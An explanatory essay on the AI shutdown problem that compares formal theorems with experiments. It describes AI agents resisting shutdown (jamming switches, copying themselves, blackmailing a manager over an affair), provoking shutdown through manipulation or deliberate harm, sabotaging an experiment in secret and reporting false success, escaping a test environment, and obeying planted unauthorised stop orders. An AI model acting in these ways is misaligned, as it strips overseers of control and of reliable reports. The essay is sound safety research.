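# Resisting Shutdown and Provoking Shutdown in AI Agents: Are the Two Failures Equally Dangerous?

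## What does it mean for an agent to resist or provoke its own shutdown?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions, such as browsing websites, running code or steering a robot. Its overseers, the people entitled to stop it, will sometimes want to do so because they have found a fault in it or changed their minds about the job. The shutdown problem is how to design an agent that leaves this decision to its overseers and still does useful work the rest of the time. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) imagined a shutdown button and asked what a capable agent would do about it. The button stands for any signal by which people tell an agent to stop.

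An agent resists shutdown when it acts in order to make its own shutdown less likely, and provokes shutdown when it acts in order to make it more likely. Either way, it interferes with its overseers' decision. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024), a leading formal treatment, uses "prevent" and "cause" for "resist" and "provoke".

Whether an agent resists or provokes its own shutdown depends on what it is trying to do. An agent that reports a fault in its own code makes its shutdown more likely, but if it does so to get the fault fixed, it isn't provoking shutdown. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that makes its shutdown less likely by taking extra care to build only obedient sub-agents. This may reassure its programmers, so that they are less likely to press the shutdown button, but the agent hasn't manipulated them.

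Resisting shutdown is the familiar worry. Provoking it sounds odd, and the legal analysis *The Law of Stop* (2026) calls it a "perverse variant". A little arithmetic explains why a machine with a job to do would try to get itself switched off, and also why it would resist.

Neither failure is open to every system. Thornley's harmless example is MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI laboratory DeepMind. MuZero does not know that people can switch it off and has no means of stopping them, so whether it shuts down depends only on what they want. Trouble starts with an agent that knows about shutdown and can influence it. (Words like "know" and "want" are shorthand here. Thornley needs only an agent that behaves as if it knew and wanted things.)

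### Why most goals favour staying on

Theorists usually model such an agent as an expected utility maximiser. The agent assigns each possible outcome a utility, a number that represents how much the agent values that outcome. For each available action, it multiplies each outcome's utility by the probability of that outcome, adds the products, and takes the action with the highest total. An action that yields a utility of 10 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise has an expected utility of 7, so the agent prefers it to an action that yields 6 for certain.

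An agent that maximises expected utility can have a reason to resist shutdown even if survival is not one of its goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the standard illustration in his book *Human Compatible*: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee and somebody switches it off halfway, the coffee does not arrive, so disabling the switch raises its expected utility. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, makes the same point that the incentive comes from the maximising and needs no built-in instinct. Russell thought that it would hold equally for a machine that cures cancer or calculates the digits of pi.

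Not every goal gives an agent an incentive to avoid shutdown. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) quotes Russell's passage and points out that Russell says the incentive follows from "more or less" any definite objective. The obvious exception is the objective of being off, and some authors, including Conitzer, have proposed building agents with exactly that goal.

An agent also may not do everything that would help it achieve its goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would serve many of his own goals, but he still would not rob a bank because he also values fairness and the rule of law. Similarly, an agent with several goals, including respect for what people want, might accept shutdown at some cost to its other goals. So even if most goals give an agent a reason to stay on, that reason may be only one of many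 considerations. How much the others weigh depends on the agent's training, and we can't determine that from the coffee robot example.

### Leave, Prevent and Cause

Thornley reduces the situation to a single choice, which he calls a shutdown-influencing state. The agent has three actions:

- **Leave** the button alone. The overseers keep full control, and the agent believes that they will press with probability *g*.
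- **Prevent**, that is, try to stop the press. The probability falls to *f*, which is lower than *g*.
- **Cause**, that is, try to bring the press about. The probability rises to *h*, which is higher than *g*.

Either the shutdown button is pressed and the agent shuts down at once, or it is not pressed and the agent carries on. The three actions change only the odds of these two results. In this simplest version, interfering takes no effort or resources, and the agent does not mind interfering as such.

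What the agent does then depends on one quantity, its lean: the value it expects if it shuts down minus the value it expects if it continues. Suppose that an action leads to a press with probability *x*. Its expected utility is *x* times the value of shutdown plus (1 − *x*) times the value of continuing, which rearranges to the value of continuing plus *x* times the lean. Subtract the same expression for Leave, and the value of continuing drops out:

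gain from interfering = (*x* − *g*) × lean

An agent's gain from preventing or causing a press of its shutdown button is the change in the probability of a press multiplied by how much more the agent values a press than no press. Preventing a press lowers that probability, so the agent gains only if it prefers no press. Causing a press raises the probability, so the agent gains only if it prefers a press. If the agent is indifferent, it gains from neither.

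Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 10 to the coffee robot and shutting down is worth 0, so its lean toward shutdown is −10. If the robot does not interfere, the overseers will press the switch with probability 0.3. The robot could lower that probability to 0.05 by jamming the switch, or raise it to 0.9. Jamming the switch changes the probability by −0.25, so the robot gains −0.25 × −10 = 2.5 in expected value.

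Its designers notice the problem and try to fix it by making shutdown attractive. They give the robot a score of 14 for shutting down when somebody presses the switch, so the lean is now +4. Jamming the switch would lose the robot a point, but getting somebody to press it would gain 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 points.

| Action | Probability of a press | Expected utility, shutdown worth 0 (lean −10) | Expected utility, shutdown worth 14 (lean +4) |
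|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 0.05 | **9.5** | 10.2 |
| Leave | 0.30 | 7.0 | 11.2 |
| Cause | 0.90 | 1.0 | **13.6** |

While looking for a shutdown reward that would make an agent obedient, Soares and colleagues found that the agent could instead resist or provoke its own shutdown. The agent tries to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if the reward is too low, and tries to get it pressed if the reward is too high, even when its job is an ordinary one.

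Interference usually takes at least some time and energy. Suppose jamming the switch delays the robot, so the coffee arrives lukewarm and is worth 8. Prevent now yields 0.95 × 8 = 7.6, still better than the 7 from leaving the switch alone. If the delay reduces the coffee's value to 7, Prevent yields 6.65 and the robot leaves the switch alone. A small lean may therefore do no harm in practice. But Soares and colleagues prove that, for any given loss from interfering, a large enough lean toward either preventing or causing shutdown makes interference worthwhile.

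The formula has the same shape on both sides of zero, but resisting and provoking cannot always change the probability of shutdown by the same amount. If overseers hardly ever press the button, so that *g* is 0.01, resisting can lower the probability by at most 0.01, whereas provoking can raise it by up to 0.99. When overseers are almost certain to press, resisting can change the probability more than provoking can. An agent with a negative lean therefore has little reason to act when shutdown is unlikely, and a strong reason when people become worried about it.

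Thornley's setting also leaves out the overseers' reasons for pressing the shutdown button. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues include them. Their robot can carry out a plan without asking, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait while a person decides whether to stop it. The robot is trying to do what the person wants but is unsure what that is. Suppose it believes the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Going ahead without asking has an expected value of 4, and switching off has a value of 0. Waiting has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7 if the person knows whether the plan is good and stops it only if it is bad, so the robot waits.

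If that person instead decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth only 2, so the robot goes ahead without waiting. If the odds are also reversed, so that the plan is probably bad, the robot switches itself off. An agent that trusts its overseers' judgement therefore has a reason to leave the decision to them. If it doesn't trust them, whether it goes ahead or shuts itself down again depends on whether the plan's expected value is positive or negative. The paper concedes that distrust is sometimes right, since a self-driving car carrying an unaccompanied toddler should not give the toddler an off-switch.

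### Three ways of provoking shutdown

"Cause" is one branch in Thornley's diagram, but it covers quite different kinds of conduct. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), who defend building agents that want to be shut down, go through the possibilities in *Shutdown-seeking AI*.

The simplest way for an agent to bring about its own shutdown is to press the button itself. A shutdown-seeking agent with access to its own off-button, they write, "will simply push it and be done". The agent doesn't have to deceive or harm anyone, but its overseers have not made the decision to shut it down.

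An agent that cannot reach its shutdown button may try to persuade the people who can to press it, honestly or by manipulation. For instance, if its designers have trained it to obey and told it not to shut itself down, its natural next step is to persuade them to lift the ban. The overseers still decide, though possibly on false grounds.

An agent may also behave badly so that its overseers press the shutdown button. Goldstein and Robinson imagine an agent whose job is to make cute pictures of animals, but which makes disturbing ones to get its users to turn it off. In the most serious form, described by Soares and colleagues, an agent with a strong enough incentive might deliberately do harm to convince its programmers that they must shut it down. The overseers may be right to press the button in these cases, since the agent really is misbehaving, and the damage comes from what the agent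 did to make them press it.

If an agent prefers to be shut down, how it pursues that depends largely on what its surroundings make easy. Locking the shutdown button as a precaution doesn't change the preference. It removes the easy and fairly harmless way to act on it, which leaves the agent with persuading people to shut it down or misbehaving so that they will.

Thornley lists several ways an agent could resist shutdown: disabling the off-switch, making promises or threats, copying itself to new servers and blocking access to the power supply. Some of these methods act on machinery and others on people, much like the methods of provoking shutdown.

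### Obeying an order, and stopping for how long

An agent resists shutdown by making people less likely to press its shutdown button, and provokes shutdown by making them more likely to press it. Whether it stops once the button is pressed, or once an overseer tells it to, is a separate matter. An agent could halt as soon as someone pressed the button, yet spend all its time before then making sure nobody did. It could also obey every order while goading people into ordering it to stop.

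Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, uses his dog to show that preferences can depend on whether a request has been made. The dog would rather eat something it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. These preferences don't contradict each other, because one applies without a request and the other applies given one. In the same way, an agent might prefer to keep working if nobody has asked it to stop, and prefer to stop if somebody has. The request may also change the agent's beliefs, because people who urgently want a machine off are probably worried about something. Thorstad uses this to argue against alarming readings of Thornley's result, because the agent in that result faces its choice before anyone has asked it for anything.

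Current experiments mostly measure whether agents obey stop orders. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted stop orders into recorded work sessions of AI agents and ran seven recent models on them in 63,000 tests. The models could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check the order's digital signature. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of software tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on recorded conversations with developers. The paper calls this resistance, which fits the everyday meaning of the word. But the models had no shutdown button to disable and no overseer to persuade beforehand, so the figures provide little evidence about whether they would act to prevent a stop order from being given.

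The same paper measured the opposite error. Its experimenters hid an unauthorised stop order, this time with no signature to check, in files that the agent read during its work. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 such runs and Anthropic's Fable 5 in one. Obeying such an order is not provoking shutdown, since the agent did nothing to bring the order about. In both cases, though, the agent is shut down without a decision from anyone entitled to make it.

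The lean also depends on how long the shutdown lasts. In Thornley's model, shutdown is permanent. *Utility indifference*, an online reference page on Arbital, describes an AI that safely stops acting and suspends itself to disk, from which people could presumably restart it. If the coffee robot expects a restart within the hour, and late coffee is worth 8 to it, its lean shrinks from −10 to −2 and the gain from jamming the switch falls from 2.5 to 0.5.

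An agent that wants to be shut down temporarily but not permanently could both provoke and resist shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson warn that, before provoking a temporary shutdown, such an agent might set up cyber defences so that nobody could disable it permanently while it was "asleep".

For the agent, then, a lean of −4 and a lean of +4 are worth the same for equal shifts in the probability of shutdown. The formula leaves out the effects on the agent's overseers. Being unable to stop a dangerous system is a different problem for them from having a working system get itself switched off at a bad moment. Most formal definitions of a safe agent forbid both kinds of interference, though a few authors would tolerate provoking shutdown or even design for it. The remaining question is whether the two failures are as symmetrical for people as they are for the agent.

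## Why do formal definitions of a shutdownable agent forbid both?

Thornley and several other theorists build on a list of five conditions in Soares and colleagues, who wanted a utility function for an agent with a shutdown button. They asked that it do at least the following:

1. Give the agent an incentive to shut down if somebody presses the button.
2. Give the agent no incentive to prevent a press.
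3. Give the agent no incentive to press the button itself, or to cause a press in some other way.
4. Give the agent an incentive to build other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, have the agent maximise its normal goal.

Condition 2 is a no-prevent condition and condition 3 is a no-cause condition. The same paper also defines a corrigible agent more broadly, as one that tolerates or helps its programmers when they try to alter it or turn it off, doesn't deceive or manipulate them, repairs or reports broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it. An agent that tricked its programmers into pressing the shutdown button would break the rule against manipulation, but one that quietly pressed its own button would break none of these rules, at least on a literal reading. The paper forbids this only when it narrows the problem to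 the shutdown button.

Thornley requires a shutdownable agent to shut down when somebody presses the button, not to try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise to pursue its goals competently. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities (2025)* has nearly the same three requirements, but uses "block" and "force" instead of "prevent" and "cause".

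Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026) keeps all five conditions and labels them S1 to S5. Under S2, the agent must not stop people from pressing the button. Under S3, it must not try to press the button or get somebody else to press it. For agents that act over many rounds, Nayebi merges S2 and S3 into one rule, C2, under which the agent never disables, hides or presses the button. C2 also forbids any action that would reduce human control more than doing nothing would.

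Nayebi's proposed utility function penalizes the two failures equally. Its most heavily weighted part gives the agent +1 for waiting for a person's decision and −1 for either acting without waiting or switching itself off unasked. These penalties don't depend on how much damage either failure would do.

Not every definition has these conditions. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) count a shutdown problem as solved if the agent's behaviour gives people an expected utility of at least zero. If having the agent off is worth zero to people, an agent that always switched itself off at once would pass. Nayebi proves that benefiting people and leaving the switch alone are logically independent. An agent can satisfy S1, S2, S3 and S5 and still do net harm, or violate S1, S2 or S3 and still do net good. Thorstad keeps the no-prevent condition but drops the no-cause condition, because he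 does not assume it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

| Definition | No-prevent condition | No-cause condition |
|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues | Condition 2 | Condition 3 |
| Thornley | Part of requirement 2 | Part of requirement 2 |
| Nayebi, one round | S2 | S3 |
| Nayebi, many rounds | Part of C2 | Part of C2 |
| Carey and Everitt | None | None |
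| Thorstad | Yes | None |

### How large should the shutdown reward be?

The coffee robot would jam its switch when shutdown was worth too little to it, and get somebody to press it when shutdown was worth too much. Soares and colleagues show how to calculate these limits. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent has a normal goal with utility function U_N, the programmers' first attempt to state what they want, which may contain mistakes. It also has a shutdown goal, which scores it c_high if it shuts down and a lower c_low if it doesn't. The simplest way to combine them is a mixed utility function, which scores the agent by U_N if nobody presses the button and by the shutdown goal if somebody does.

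An agent with this mixed function will shut down after a press, because c_high is greater than c_low. If shutdown were its only goal, the size of c_high wouldn't matter, since adding the same amount to all of an agent's scores, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves its choices unchanged. With the mixed function, though, the agent compares c_high with the score it can get under U_N, so the programmers have to decide how much a shutdown counts in units of the normal goal.

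Suppose that the agent's default action is worth *v* if the button stays unpressed, which happens with probability *p*. The agent could instead resist, at a cost of *k* to its normal goal, and so raise the probability of staying on by *d*. Its expected utilities are:

- Default: *p* × *v* + (1 − *p*) × c_high
- Resist: (*p* + *d*) × (*v* − *k*) + (1 − *p* − *d*) × c_high

Subtracting the default from the alternative gives the gain from resisting:

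*d* × (*v* − *k* − c_high) − *p* × *k*

Resisting gives the agent an extra chance of being on rather than off, which is the first term. The second term is the cost of resisting in the cases where the agent would have stayed on anyway. The gain is positive when

c_high < (*v* − *k*) − *p* × *k* / *d*

This is their Theorem 1. For any such way of resisting, there is a shutdown reward low enough that the agent will use it. Theorem 2 is the mirror image. If the agent can pay *k* to lower its probability of staying on by *d*, it will do so when

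c_high > (*v* − *k*) + *p* × *k* / *d*

For example, suppose the default action is worth 10 and the button has a 0.5 chance of being pressed. Interfering lowers the action's value to 9 and changes the probability of a press to 0.1 if the agent resists or 0.9 if it provokes shutdown. So *k* is 1, *d* is 0.4, and *p* × *k* / *d* is 1.25. The agent resists if the shutdown reward is below 7.75, provokes shutdown if it is above 10.25, and does neither in between.

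| Shutdown reward | Expected utility of leaving the button alone | Expected utility of resisting | Expected utility of provoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.5 | **8.8** | 7.2 |
| 9 | **9.5** | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 10 | **10.0** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 11 | 10.5 | 9.2 | **10.8** |

Soares and colleagues suggest setting c_high equal to the most utility the agent can get with the button unpressed, which is 10 here, so that the agent is indifferent.

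A reward of 10 is inside the safe band, but it is only 0.25 from the provoking edge, compared with 2.25 from the resisting edge. This is because the penalty for interference appears only in U_N, which applies only if the button stays unpressed. An agent that resists will probably stay on and incur the penalty, while one that provokes will probably be shut down, so its expected penalty is only 0.1. If the agent could make a press certain, provoking would carry no penalty and the upper edge of the band would be exactly 10. In this model, then, an agent whose designers have balanced the two goals is more easily tipped into provoking its shutdown than into resisting it.

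The safe band exists only because interfering lowers the agent's utility. If interfering lowers it by 0.1 instead of 1, the band shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025, a tenth of its former width. Soares and colleagues conclude more generally that the less utility an agent loses through manipulation, the closer c_high must be to the balancing value. More capable agents would presumably lose less.

The band also moves with the agent's prospects. Suppose the programmers fix the reward at 10. If the agent's prospects then improve, so that carrying on is worth 13, the band runs from 10.75 to 13.25, the reward is below it, and the agent resists. If carrying on falls to 9, the band runs from 6.75 to 9.25, the reward is above it, and the agent provokes. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that wins the lottery and so has a reason to avoid shutdown. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*,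 an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the opposite case, in which an agent suffers a setback, expects less from its normal goal, and presses the button to collect the shutdown reward. Even an agent with an ordinary job and a carefully chosen reward could therefore resist shutdown when its prospects improve and provoke it when they worsen. Utility indifference is meant to fix this by adjusting the reward as the agent's prospects change.

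### Thornley's three theorems

Soares and colleagues' results apply to agents that maximise expected utility. Thornley proves three theorems about a wider class of agents, whose preferences need only satisfy certain conditions.

His First Theorem extends the coffee robot's pattern to these agents: in a shutdown-influencing state, one that prefers to stay on will reliably choose Prevent, and one that prefers to be shut down will reliably choose Cause. The theorem has six conditions:

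- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.
- It is indifferent to shifts of probability between outcomes that it ranks equally.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
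- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers.

Some philosophers reject several of these conditions as requirements of rationality, but that doesn't help a designer much unless a useful agent can violate one of them. Thornley looks for a condition that such an agent could violate. An agent that can't think one step ahead would be of little use, and one that didn't care about better odds would lack minimal good sense. The most natural candidate is the third condition, because one could train an agent to dislike tampering with its button. Thornley thinks this can be at most part of the solution. If engineers punish an agent for blocking its button, it may learn a general aversion to tampering, or it may learn only to avoid the methods they tested and still be willing to build a decoy button. They also couldn't tell whether the aversion was strong enough to stop the agent when it had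 an unusually good opportunity to tamper.

The First Theorem would be harmless if agents seldom had a preference about shutdown. The Second Theorem shows why useful agents will often have one. It assumes that preferences are transitive, complete, and independent of which other options are available. An agent has complete preferences if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Under these conditions, if the agent is indifferent between X and Y, anything it prefers to X it also prefers to Y, and it prefers Y to anything worse than X.

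Thornley's example is an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run, which ends in an early shutdown, or a long one. To be useful, it has to prefer more facts to fewer among runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. The agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of these pairs, because it can value each short run the same as at most one long run, so it has a preference in at least 30.

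An agent that cares only about the number of facts is indifferent when the two runs yield the same number. In 15 of the remaining pairs, the long run yields more facts, so the agent would resist shutdown. In the other 15, the short run yields more, so the agent would provoke shutdown to get them, even though it doesn't value being off for its own sake.

The Third Theorem makes it less likely that such agents will be deterred by what they must give up to interfere, as they are inside the safe band, if they are patient, meaning willing to accept less now in exchange for more later. It again assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, transitive and independent of the other options available. It also assumes that the agent is indifferent between two histories with the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown. For every trade the agent is patient enough to accept, it will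 give something up early either to prevent a later shutdown or to cause one. The more patient it is, the more it will give up.

Suppose the fact-discovering agent would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, which requires little patience. Suppose also that it doesn't care whether it is shut down tomorrow or stays on and finds nothing. Then it prefers finding no facts today and 101 tomorrow to finding 50 today and being shut down before it can find more, so it will give up the 50 facts if doing so prevents the shutdown. Even if the agent is exactly indifferent between continuing and being shut down, it will give something up to prevent shutdown whenever it can slightly improve what comes after, and to cause shutdown whenever what comes after has become slightly worse. Designers could make an agent impatient enough to ignore such trades, but that would also make it less useful.

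Nayebi proves a related impossibility result for agents that maximise a single reward summed over time. In his construction, switching off earns zero forever, some states that people regard as catastrophic earn a positive reward, and the agent can rewire itself to receive a very high constant reward. He shows that no single reward function can satisfy all five conditions across every environment of this kind. His proposal avoids this result by ranking several utilities, with the safety ones first.

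### Why complete preferences leave a knife edge

With complete preferences, an agent can be neutral about shutdown only at a point of exact balance. If a particular shutdown is exactly as good as a long run with 3 facts, then it is worse than a long run with 4 facts and better than one with 2. Because interfering with shutdown takes effort, the agent also has no reason to interfere when the options are nearly balanced, but this range is narrow when interfering takes little effort.

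*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, an online essay, shows that the problem comes from what people want of the agent. It considers three outcomes, which for the coffee robot could be delivering hot coffee, delivering lukewarm coffee and being switched off. The robot should spend some effort to deliver hot coffee instead of lukewarm, but none to move between being off and delivering either kind of coffee, in either direction. If its preferences are complete, it must then be indifferent between being off and delivering either kind, or close enough to indifferent that changing the outcome isn't worth the effort. But if it is indifferent between being off and both kinds of coffee, it must also be indifferent between the two kinds, and then it won't bother to keep the coffee hot. As the range of outcomes grows, small differences in preference can no longer hide this contradiction.

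The contradiction requires both bans. If designers forbid only resisting, they can build a robot that ranks being off above hot coffee and hot coffee above lukewarm. Its preferences are complete and it never gives anything up to stay on, but it will try to get itself switched off. If they forbid only provoking, they can keep the original coffee robot, which ranks being off last. It never tries to get switched off, but it will jam the switch. Each ban is easy to satisfy if designers accept the other failure, which is a good reason to state both but also makes it tempting to drop one.

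Another way out is to give up completeness. An agent can have a preferential gap between two options, which means that it prefers neither, even if one of them is slightly improved. Somebody who can't decide between two very different careers will usually stay undecided if one of them offers an extra ten pounds a year, whereas somebody who was exactly indifferent would take the extra money. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have such gaps between histories of different lengths.

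### Danger, usefulness and who decides

People rarely ask why an agent shouldn't resist shutdown. The no-cause condition, which forbids an agent from causing its own shutdown, needs more defence but receives less. Some of the reasons given for it concern danger, and others concern usefulness.

Soares and colleagues write that an incentive to resist shutdown "seems strongly undesirable", but that an incentive to provoke it is "potentially very dangerous", because an agent might deliberately do harm to get its button pressed. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* describes the same worry as an incentive to scare the user. Nayebi requires the agent to be truthful partly so that it can't trick people into pressing the switch. An agent that simply presses its own button poses none of these dangers.

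An agent that presses its own shutdown button is still useless, but it would be hard to fault without the third condition, which forbids causing the press. The agent shuts down after the press, doesn't prevent the press, and builds no other agents. Condition 5 requires it to pursue its normal goal only "otherwise", which no longer applies once it has pressed the button. If pressing the button doesn't set back its normal goal, the agent passes every condition except the third. Soares and colleagues don't give this as a reason for including the third condition, but it follows from their list. Thornley's informal definition has a similar gap. Under that definition, an agent is shutdownable if it shuts down when people want it to, so an agent that is always off qualifies trivially.

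Usefulness also affects danger. Thornley points out that if the best that researchers can do is build shutdownable agents that aren't useful, AI developers may choose to build useful agents that aren't shutdownable. An agent that kept switching itself off would be easy to control, but companies would be unlikely to deploy it when they could have one that resists shutdown and finishes its work, so building it wouldn't reduce the danger from other agents.

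Another reason to forbid both is that either one takes the choice about shutdown away from people. Thornley describes human control over the button as "challenged" whether the agent chooses Prevent or Cause. In the discussion beneath *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, one participant explains the button's purpose by saying that people want to be able to choose whether somebody presses it. An agent takes that choice away if it presses the button when they don't want it pressed or blocks it when they do. This reason applies equally to both failures, but it doesn't show how bad each one is, because losing the choice over whether to stop a dangerous system is clearly worse than losing it over a harmless one.

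### Must the probability of shutdown stay constant?

The participant was answering a question about an agent that interferes without changing the overall probability of a press. Suppose the coffee robot would ordinarily deliver hot coffee 40% of the time and lukewarm coffee 30% of the time, and be switched off the other 30%. It prefers hot coffee to lukewarm, but has no preference between being off and delivering either. It could get people to press the switch in two-thirds of the cases in which the coffee would be lukewarm, and prevent an equal number of presses in cases where it could then deliver hot coffee. It would now deliver hot coffee 60% of the time and lukewarm coffee 10% of the time. It would still be off 30% of the time, but it would largely decide when the presses happen.

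An agent can also change the probability of shutdown without interfering. When Thornley presented his theorems online, a reader objected that a competent agent will always lower this probability, since people have less reason to stop an agent that does its job well. The reader worried that an agent required to keep the probability constant would behave perversely. For example, it might stir up fears about AI to offset the trust its good work had earned.

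Thornley agreed that we don't want agents to keep the probability of shutdown constant in all situations, but replied that his theorem is about shutdown-influencing states, in which the agent can influence only the probability of shutdown. He wants the agent to have no preference between its available actions in those states, because an agent with such preferences would resist people's attempts to shut it down. This requirement also rules out provoking shutdown, although he gave only resistance as his reason. An agent that makes good coffee and so becomes less likely to be switched off isn't in a shutdown-influencing state, because its actions also affect the coffee.

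This answers the objection, but it leaves open what the two conditions require in the much more common cases where an action affects both the work and the probability of shutdown. Another participant in the discussion of *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* imagines an AI that is supposed to make money for its owner and persuades the government to pay a monthly stipend to everyone who runs a money-making AI. The stipend could be a legitimate way to make money or a bribe to keep the AI running. One suggested answer is to check whether the AI's reasoning counted the lower chance of shutdown as an advantage, a disadvantage or a neutral side effect. That would require much better tools for reading an AI's reasoning than the participants assume exist, and the one who raised the case replied that motives are hard to judge even in people.

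## What is lost when an agent resists shutdown?

The coffee robot could disable its off switch on Monday and deliver good coffee all week. Nobody would be worse off until something went wrong and someone tried to turn it off. The harm from resisting shutdown therefore depends on what else is wrong with the agent, and an agent with no other faults could resist for a long time before anyone noticed.

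### How the damage builds up

Suppose the robot's milk has gone off and it is serving ten bad cups an hour. The staff take two hours to notice. If the switch works, they can then stop the robot at once, after 20 bad cups. If the robot has jammed the switch and they need another six hours to get it under control, the total is 80. More generally, the harm from a fault is the damage it does per hour multiplied by the hours people take to notice it and stop the agent. An agent that resists shutdown takes longer to stop, whatever the fault is.

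That makes a jammed switch worse than most other faults. The programmers may have described the job badly, a thief may have stolen the password, or an update may have broken something. These faults need different repairs, but most repairs begin with stopping the agent, so resistance gets in the way of them all. The robot may resist even if it agrees with the staff that the milk is bad. If its score counts deliveries, a bad cup adds as much to the score as a good one, so the robot has the same reason to stay on as it had before the milk turned.

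Faults can continue for some time even when no agent resists shutdown. In *The Law of Stop*, two language models independently coded reports of harm from AI, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. In the cases where people could in principle have stopped the system but didn't, they mostly lacked the technical means if it was an AI agent, and mostly lacked the legal or institutional power if the harm was false information or financial loss.

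The same article describes how OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to understand the program that scored them, so this wasn't resistance to shutdown. But it would presumably have taken longer to stop agents that were also trying to stay on.

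An agent that stays on after people want it off may act in ways that make the next attempt to stop it harder. It might gain access to more systems or hand its work to other agents, so that stopping it in one place could leave the activity running elsewhere. Suppose each attempt to stop the agent works 90% of the time, regardless of earlier failures. Three attempts in a row will then all fail about once in a thousand cases. If instead each failure halves the chance that the next attempt works, all three will fail about 43 times in a thousand. These numbers are invented to illustrate why being able to try again is less reassuring when each failure makes the next attempt less likely to work.

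Finally, the agent has a reason to hide what it is doing. People who see an agent resist will look for another way to turn it off, so an agent that can foresee this does better by appearing to cooperate. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behavior in a simulated AI company, although the dispute there was over an experiment and not a shutdown. After its managers overruled its objections to the experiment, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with it in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. In one of those 11 runs, it reasoned that if it cancelled the job openly, the staff would probably restart it. It then reported a success, and admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked very specific questions.

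Most models that interfered told the team about it. Of the other 11 models, only one hid its interference, and only once in 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues also deliberately searched for scenarios that would produce bad behaviour, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. Still, hidden resistance does damage that open resistance doesn't, because people who wrongly believe they have a working stop button will give the agent more access and watch it less closely.

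People can undo some of the damage. They can repair a jammed switch once they find it, provided they have another way to stop the robot in the meantime. They can restore deleted files from a backup and perhaps recover lost money, but they can't take back a published secret or bring back someone who has died. If they uncover hidden resistance, they can slowly recheck the decisions they made while they trusted the agent. The greater danger is that the agent uses the time it gained to reach a position where no remaining method of stopping it works, because people then can't correct its other faults either.

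### Thirteen models and a list of maths problems

Schlatter and colleagues (2026) ran what Thorstad calls the most comprehensive test of whether current models resist shutdown. By his account, they asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of maths problems and to request each new one with a command. Partway through, the model saw a notice that its next request would run a script to shut it down. The experimenters counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Unlike the stop orders in *ShutdownMod*, this set-up gave the models a way to interfere.

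The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, since the experimenters had given the models a job and no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. The more interesting question is what happened when the instructions said something about shutdown. Telling the models to comply with shutdown requests cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but Grok 4 needed much more:

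| What the instructions said about shutdown | Runs in which Grok 4 resisted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 88% to 95% (range for the three models) |
| Comply with it | 72% |
| Comply even if it interferes with the current task | 67% |
| It takes priority over literally any other instruction | 2% |

The set-up first appeared in 2025, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tried a similar one on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Their instructions said that shutdown took precedence over everything else and that the way to comply was to keep asking for the next problem. Thorstad reports that this eliminated the resistance. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. The models still complied when told that they would be wiped and replaced with a better model, a situation in which one would expect a wish to survive to affect their behaviour. In another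 version, the order to shut down came only after the model had finished the maths, and all three complied every time.

This is good evidence that the models were trying to finish their task and didn't mind being off in itself. It is weaker evidence that there is nothing to worry about, because the coffee robot doesn't mind being off in itself either, and unfinished maths problems give a model the same kind of reason to resist as undelivered coffee gives the robot. The re-test also showed that a sentence or two clearly ranking the instructions could stop these models from acting on that reason.

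Thorstad concludes that developers should make sure shutdown requests are clear and give reasons, especially when the stakes are high. That seems right, and it takes little effort. But someone has to think of it beforehand, and a model that obeys a well-written request may still resist a hasty one.

### The blackmail test

In the maths experiment, resisting hurt nobody, but in an Anthropic test (Lynch and colleagues, 2025), Claude Opus 4 could resist in a way that would hurt someone. The model worked for a fictional company and could read the company's email, which showed that it was about to shut the model down and that the person responsible was having an affair. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair unless the shutdown was called off. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* puts the rate at up to 96%.

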